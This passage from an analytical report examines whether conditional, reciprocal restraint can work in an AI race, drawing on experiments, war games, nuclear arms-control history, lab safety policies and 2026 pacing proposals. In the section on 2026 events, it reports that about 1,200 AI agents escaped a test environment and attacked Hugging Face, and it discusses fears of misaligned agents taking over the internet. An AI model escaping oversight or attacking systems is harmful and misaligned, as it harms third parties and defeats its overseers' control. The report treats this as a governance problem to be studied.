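With a maximum risk of 10 percent, the whole race is a deadlock too. At 60 and 90 percent, it would be a stag hunt if players had to choose Safe or Unsafe for the whole race. But they could switch between rounds, and a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, playing Unsafe once carries a 10 percent risk and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

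Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's willingness to gamble would influence how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe in 56 percent of decisions at both risk levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their behaviour in the race.

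The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing these first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than players in the other groups in a direct comparison. But South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk had no significant effect.

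Those regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. They were exploratory, so their findings are less secure than a successful prediction would have been. The clearest pattern is reciprocity. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

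Even the reciprocity result depends on which regression is used. The preregistered regression allowed some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout. In it, the estimated effect of a rival's Unsafe move on a player who had just played Safe was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

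The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's opening move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The models by Stafford and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues give better reasons than this experiment to worry that whoever is behind will gamble.

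The experiment's design also limits how far its results apply to an AI race. Only a winner faced the risk, so a player who stayed behind an unsafe rival gave up the prize but was safe, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm the loser as much as the winner. Participants saw every move at the end of the round, so nobody could cheat in secret, and they could not negotiate. Most were in their twenties and played for a few pounds, and governments would take the stakes of an AI race far more seriously. Still, the experiment gives reason to be wary of reciprocity, because people who copy their rivals will copy unsafe conduct too.

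### What role-play exercises add

Role-play exercises involve more knowledgeable participants and more realistic choices. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and geopolitics. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. Teams in other sessions have reached international agreements, which then came under strain.

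*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of RAND's exercises in which participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits the models of a winnable race, in which believing that a lead is decisive is enough to undermine restraint.

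But no player in that exercise could respond as China, so it could not test whether retaliation or reassurance works. Even when both sides have players, the organisers decide the consequences of each move. In Paris, for example, the moderator judged that export controls made war more likely. Starting assumptions also largely determined the outcome in two sessions of another tabletop game. People won easily when the scenario gave the United States a competent government that feared catastrophe and led a pause. They lost when it gave those qualities instead to China, which had much less leverage.

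Participants in scenario exercises know that nothing they do will hurt anyone, and organisers rarely run the same scenario often enough to separate a pattern from the quirks of one group. The exercises are good for finding options and misunderstandings that a game-theoretic model leaves out, but they can't establish how often rivals would cooperate.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

Governments have faced this problem in practice with weapons. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear bombs without signing a treaty. The American and British governments had announced a one-year halt from 31 October, on condition that the Soviet Union also stopped. Experts from both sides had concluded that summer that a network of about 180 stations could detect most tests, but nobody built it. Each side relied on its own instruments, which detected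 explosions in the atmosphere well but small ones underground poorly.

The Soviet Union tested twice in early November. American instruments detected both explosions, and President Eisenhower said that they released the United States from its promise, but he kept to it anyway. This leniency seems to have worked, because the three countries then refrained from testing for almost three years. In 1959 the Soviet government publicly declared a trigger strategy, under which it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

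France, an American ally that had not promised to refrain from testing, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and gave the French tests as one of its reasons. It exploded the first bomb within two days and dozens more over the next two months, including the largest in history.

The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but it needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. A Soviet series of that size must have taken months to prepare, and the moratorium did not forbid preparation. The Soviet Union therefore gained a head start even though its defection was detected quickly. A pause on training AI models would have the same weakness if a laboratory could use the time to assemble chips, data and code for when the pause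 ended.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without the others' help. They did not ban underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect for them.

### Limits on strategic weapons

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their strategic nuclear weapons. Their first agreements froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and restricted defences against them. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and a joint commission met in private to discuss suspected violations. Later treaties also limited warheads and added on-site inspections. The last of them, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year.

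Each side could also monitor the other independently, and negotiators may want the same for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. It explicitly supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance.

The best-known violation was a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and in 1983 American satellites found this one deep inland. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States kept protesting but did not build a forbidden radar in return, and it eventually made removal of the Soviet one a condition of signing a new treaty on strategic weapons. In 1989 the Soviet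 foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government agreed to dismantle the radar.

That punishment was limited, like the offence, and left the rest of the bargain in place. The two governments responded with similar care when relations were much worse. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications, but it could reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

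Careful retaliation did not preserve the agreements indefinitely. In 1986 the United States abandoned the limits of an unratified 1979 treaty, partly over alleged Soviet violations. In 2002 it left the missile defence treaty, after six months' notice, because it wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. New START expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. Reciprocity helped with disputes while both sides wanted limits, but it did not stop a government from abandoning them once it no longer preferred mutual restraint.

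### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each inspected the other's sites until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001.

According to the United States, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile in 2008. American intelligence officials later explained that the tests had escaped notice because each looked legal by itself. Russia, they said, fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Taken together, the tests showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

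The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its launchers in Romania. Diplomacy and restrictions on two Russian companies did not stop Russia from deploying the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned type within weeks. By then the American government also wanted such missiles for use against China, which had built hundreds and had never joined the treaty.

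The United States withdrew eleven years after the first alleged test. With the payoffs used for the AI race and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the threat of permanent retaliation deters cheating only if the retaliation would come within about eight years. The comparison is rough because nobody knows Russia's payoffs, but a government that expected such a slow response had little to fear from cheating. Even the withdrawal may not have hurt Russia much, because a return to open competition gave it the freedom it wanted.

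### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. The convention has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another can do little more than consult the other members or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

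Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that did secret weapons research under the cover of civilian pharmaceutical work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States said it suspected an accident at a weapons facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. The doubt lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

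The response was almost entirely diplomatic. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in private and negotiated visits to suspect sites, but the visits ended after a few years amid disputes. Neither country resumed making biological weapons. Both had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones, so retaliating in kind would have gained them nothing. Soviet leaders probably realised this. The convention remains in force but still has no inspectors, and the United States continues to accuse Russia of having an offensive programme.

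Secrecy also hid compliance. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found none. Without verification, the ban had not convinced the side that was cheating that its rival was complying.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Reciprocity worked best in the strategic arms agreements, where conditions were more favourable than they are for AI. Missiles, silos and submarines are large enough to count. A state that hid 50 warheads beyond New START's limit would have increased its deployed arsenal by only 3 percent. A new type of missile takes years to develop and deploy. Above all, each side had submarines that could retaliate even after a surprise attack. The United States could spend six years arguing about the Krasnoyarsk radar because the radar could not have left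 it defenceless. A government that expects a secret training run to produce a decisive lead cannot wait that long to respond.

Of the inputs to AI, chips and data centres are the most like weapons that can be counted. Algorithms are more like biological research, which small teams can do in ordinary buildings and which looks much like legitimate work. An accident and a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme after about fifteen years. That supports the case for whistleblower programmes, but it also shows that a government relying on them alone could wait that long to discover a violation.

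AI technology also advances quickly compared with the pace of past arms talks. The talks that produced the 1972 agreements took two and a half years. One of the studies described earlier estimated that algorithms improve sixfold each year. At that rate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall almost 90-fold in two and a half years. Fujimoto and Benz add that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and may give less weight to national interests.

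According to one history of nuclear policy, the United States tried to lock in its advantage while it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and the era of arms control began only after most of the gap had disappeared. The best American and Chinese AI models are now only months apart, but America's large lead in computing power could tempt it to try to lock in its advantage again.

Some lessons from these cases depend less on the technology. Violators used permitted activities as cover in three of the four cases: preparations for testing, missile tests from a fixed launcher, and pharmaceutical research. France in 1960 and China in the 2010s each weakened a bargain they were not part of. An AI agreement would need rules about preparation as well as training, inspections that last at least as long as the limits, and some way to deal with laboratories in countries outside the agreement.

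Four cases are a small and biased sample, however. All of them involve Washington and Moscow, so they don't show whether China would respond in the same way. Most rivals never sign an agreement, and Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare in history. Of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have accepted treaty limits on the size of their arsenals.

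Governments tend to sign agreements where they expect to comply, where they would give up little, or where they can already watch each other. Suppose that only 10 of 100 pairs of rivals sign agreements and that 9 of those agreements last. The 90 percent survival rate leaves out the 90 pairs that could not agree, and an AI race may resemble those pairs more closely. The historical record also overstates compliance, because historians can count only the violations that somebody discovered. Without Pasechnik's defection and the Sverdlovsk leak, the Biological Weapons Convention might well be considered a success today.

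## Do laboratories and governments already make restraint conditional on their rivals?

No treaty limits how fast anyone may develop AI, but the leading laboratories have written their own safety policies, and parts of these depend on what rivals do. A competitor can read such a policy as a strategy in a repeated game, because it sets out when the company will hold back and what would make it stop holding back.

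### Safety policies with a clause about rivals

Anthropic once promised restraint with few conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

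Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the reasoning at more length. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. In the notation used here, Anthropic fears the payoff S. The policy also says that Anthropic's previous policy applied whether or not other developers did the same. That isn't quite right, because a footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

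Anthropic makes promises about competitors in an appendix to the July policy. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
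- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The promises to delay do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The gap is wide because the second promise requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single laboratory could release Anthropic from it by keeping its safety work secret. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 90 percent chance of getting such evidence about each one, the promise would apply only 59 percent of the time.

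Under the policy, the second promise would apply again if the careless rival improved and could prove it, which makes the policy more forgiving than grim trigger. But Anthropic judges the evidence itself. A designated member of staff approves decisions about models, and the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with a separate trust. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A rival that relies on the policy must therefore also guess how long its terms will last.

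OpenAI's clause covers the opposite case, in which a rival's conduct lets the company loosen its own requirements. When OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

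That last condition stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, since neither may go below the other, but the most careless company can still set the standard for everyone else. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 10, 10 and 4 on some scale. The two careful ones could each lower theirs to just above 4, as long as they judged that doing so would hardly change the overall risk.

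The clause applies only when a rival releases a system, so OpenAI would respond late if the rival took a shortcut during training. The announcement includes no rule for restoring the original safeguards if the rival improves. OpenAI may not keep the clause, because it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

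Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| | What triggers the clause | Who judges | Way back to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Loss of a significant lead, or a lack of strong evidence that all rivals are careful | Anthropic | Yes, if the lead returns or all rivals prove they are careful |
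| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind | Not specified |

These clauses are weak threats. A laboratory that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so reduces its own disadvantage, but it doesn't slow the rival down. Retaliation failed partly for this reason in Han and colleagues' short races. The clauses protect a company against the sucker's payoff, S, but do little to reduce a rival's temptation payoff, T. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could do more good, because it gives a rival that would prefer a safe race to an unsafe one a reason to show its safety work.

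### Offers and pauses in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond safeguards and discussed a pause. Fortune (2026) reports that it favoured one only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop "under the same conditions". Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one other laboratory would always refuse. That may be too cynical, but the offer is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants. Anthropic gives up nothing until others accept, so a company that preferred to race could make the same offer if it expected a refusal.

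In a report that week quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of innovation.

The subject became more urgent in July, when about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the legal problems of slowing down together, calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

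On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They also wanted Washington to support an international framework, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees were asking for the means to enforce a later promise to slow down, which their employers could not supply alone.

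OpenAI restrained itself that summer regardless of what Anthropic or Google did. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also kept a significant amount of research on its Astra model and on cybersecurity paused until the work could meet a tougher security standard. These pauses depended on OpenAI's own safeguards. They are evidence that a laboratory will sometimes slow down after a scare, but not that it would stay slow while a rival overtook it.

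### Amodei's plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, the head of Anthropic argues that the whole industry should slow down (Amodei, 2026). He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

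Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, embedded evaluators, regardless of what others did. In the second, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which requires the other companies' participation and probably the government's permission. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. The steps need not come strictly in that order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should work together voluntarily while legislators prepare laws, because passing laws takes time.

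Other leaders replied within hours. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed with the call to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the laboratory xAI, endorsed the idea but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a variation of the proposal.

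The leaders agreed less than their endorsements suggest. Musk's version would protect the public from misuse of a new model, but it would make an agreement on the pace of development harder to keep. A company that followed his advice would release less while developing just as fast, like the cheater in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress.

Amodei (2026) added some detail on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, both to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely and to pace the frontier more generally. One possible limit is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,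 Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Without any assurance about its rivals, Anthropic will wait only 14 days, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the proposed legal delay, and the rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment. The difference between the two delays gives a rough idea of how much more a laboratory will do when its rivals must do the same. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment, so the company may lengthen or drop it.

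Anthropic has sometimes given up more than two weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports the postponed training run discussed earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei also wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. If so, a laboratory in front can manage some unilateral restraint. Restraint would be harder for a laboratory level with its rivals, a situation in which Anthropic's written promises also no longer apply.

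The table separates what the companies do alone from what depends on others. It leaves out general expressions of support.

| | Does alone | Does depending on rivals | Asks governments for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait, a delayed training run | Delays to match careful rivals; pauses if other laboratories in several countries stop too | Mandatory evaluators, a 60- to 90-day wait, help with antitrust law, coordination with China |
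| OpenAI | Paused training in the summer; agreed to evaluators | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | Rules and safeguards set by democratic governments |
| Employees who signed the July statement | – | – | Tools for a slowdown and an international framework |

Even Anthropic's position is hard to read as a strategy. In June it set out conditions for a pause, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He may believe a pause is desirable only under conditions that will never arise, and a rival deciding whether to reciprocate would want to know whether that is his view.

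Anthropic also hopes that competitors will copy its good practices without any bargain, which Amodei calls a race to the top. For instance, job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice encourage other companies to adopt it. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others both to adopt its safeguards and to race toward superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the safeguards are inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

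### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competitors that agree to slow down may be violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

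A promise by several laboratories to develop models more slowly could count as a restriction on output. If a court saw it only that way, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The firm thinks a court would look very differently at laboratories that invested in safety research together while each chose its own timetable. But that arrangement would leave out the limit on pace that the laboratories need to agree on.

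Announcing a conditional offer in public may not avoid the antitrust problem. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, because an executive had told investors on a public call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. Valassis settled, and the case concerned prices rather than safety, but it suggests that a chief executive who says "we will slow down if you do" without the government's approval takes a legal risk.

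Embedded evaluators avoid this difficulty because each company can admit them on its own. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would also avoid it, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. For voluntary limits, Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

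Some critics suspect that slowing down would suit whoever is in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that when Anthropic's chief executive asked everyone to slow down, the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford the proposed rules. It also objects to personal and financial ties between Anthropic and the evaluators that Amodei favours. It says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, or $200 million a year, which is more than many start-ups could spend.

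An agreement can protect both the public and the incumbents, so even if Anthropic would profit from one, the danger may be real. An agreement's design matters more than the motive behind it. A limit on the most capable models binds the leaders first and gives smaller companies time to catch up, whereas a fixed cost for every developer falls hardest on newcomers. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. A useful test of any proposal is whether it lets a newcomer approach the frontier and then holds it to the same limit as Anthropic.

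### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected Amodei's request for a slowdown, repeating that whoever wins AI wins. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

On 29 September, less than three weeks after the essay, Trump and six executives nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Under the accord, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check its controls, works with an outside auditor, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the results.

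The accord does not limit the pace of development, and nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" while continuing to support rapid development and more data centres. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

For a repeated game, the useful parts are the outside auditors and the signatories' promise to meet regularly and develop common standards. Those meetings could produce a shared definition of a safety shortcut, which the companies need to recognise one. The signatories also left open whether their measures would become law. Until then, a company that broke the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps new regulation, but no penalty agreed by its rivals.

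### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI during the Chinese state visit to the United States in September. Amodei notes in his second essay that the White House also took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The hotline addresses a weakness of retaliation, which is that a government may mistake an accident for an attack. If escaped agents like those in the Hugging Face attack had entered Chinese systems, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for a deliberate attack by the American government. A quick explanation could prevent a needless response. But the government responsible for an incident must learn of it and choose to report it, so the hotline is better suited to explaining accidents than to revealing secret training runs.

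In November the two governments added a statement on human control of major military decisions. It is similar to the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such statements concern how armed forces use AI and don't limit how fast either country develops it. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because from outside, a system that advises a commander looks much like one whose recommendations the commander always follows.

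The obstacle to an agreement on the pace of AI development is that China is behind. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis in the proposal, although a state newspaper has reasons to exaggerate. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

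China would therefore accept the disadvantages of restraint without getting any relief from the controls. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, by contrast, the leader rewards the follower by sharing knowledge. An American government could defend the controls as a way to keep its lead, and it might be right. But if it kept them, it would need to offer China something else in return for slowing down.

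### Which parts of a trigger strategy exist?

To use a trigger strategy, rivals need a limit they both know, a way to observe breaches, a response each expects, and a way to return to restraint. The table compares these requirements with the steps taken by early December 2026.

| | Between American laboratories | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limit | None on pace; the accord covers controls and audits | None on development |
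| Way to observe breaches | Partial: embedded evaluators and outside auditors | Each side's own intelligence; the hotline depends on self-reporting |
| Known response | Partial: each company's clauses about its own safeguards | None agreed |
| Route back | Only in Anthropic's policy | None agreed |

The laboratories have more of the elements of a repeated-game strategy, but these elements don't work together. Evaluators at Anthropic can check whether the company waits its promised 14 days, but OpenAI has not said what it would do if Anthropic didn't wait. OpenAI's clause applies when a released model lacks safeguards, so a rival could double its pace of development without triggering it. No laboratory has publicly promised to return to slower development after a rival speeds up and then slows down again.

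The governments have not agreed on a limit. Until they do, better monitoring would show each side how fast the other is moving, but not whether it has broken a promise.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the proposed pause from 2035 to 2040 that Gan tested, includes start and end dates for restraint, which a bargain needs and none of the 2026 agreements has. But those dates don't settle how the countries would return to restraint after a breach. If one country cheated in 2037, the other would still need to decide whether to end the pause for good or suspend it until the cheating stopped.

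Gan's results suggest that the two governments would also have to agree in advance on how to limit computing capacity or make monitoring cheaper, and on how quickly inspectors must detect a violation at each stage of the pause.
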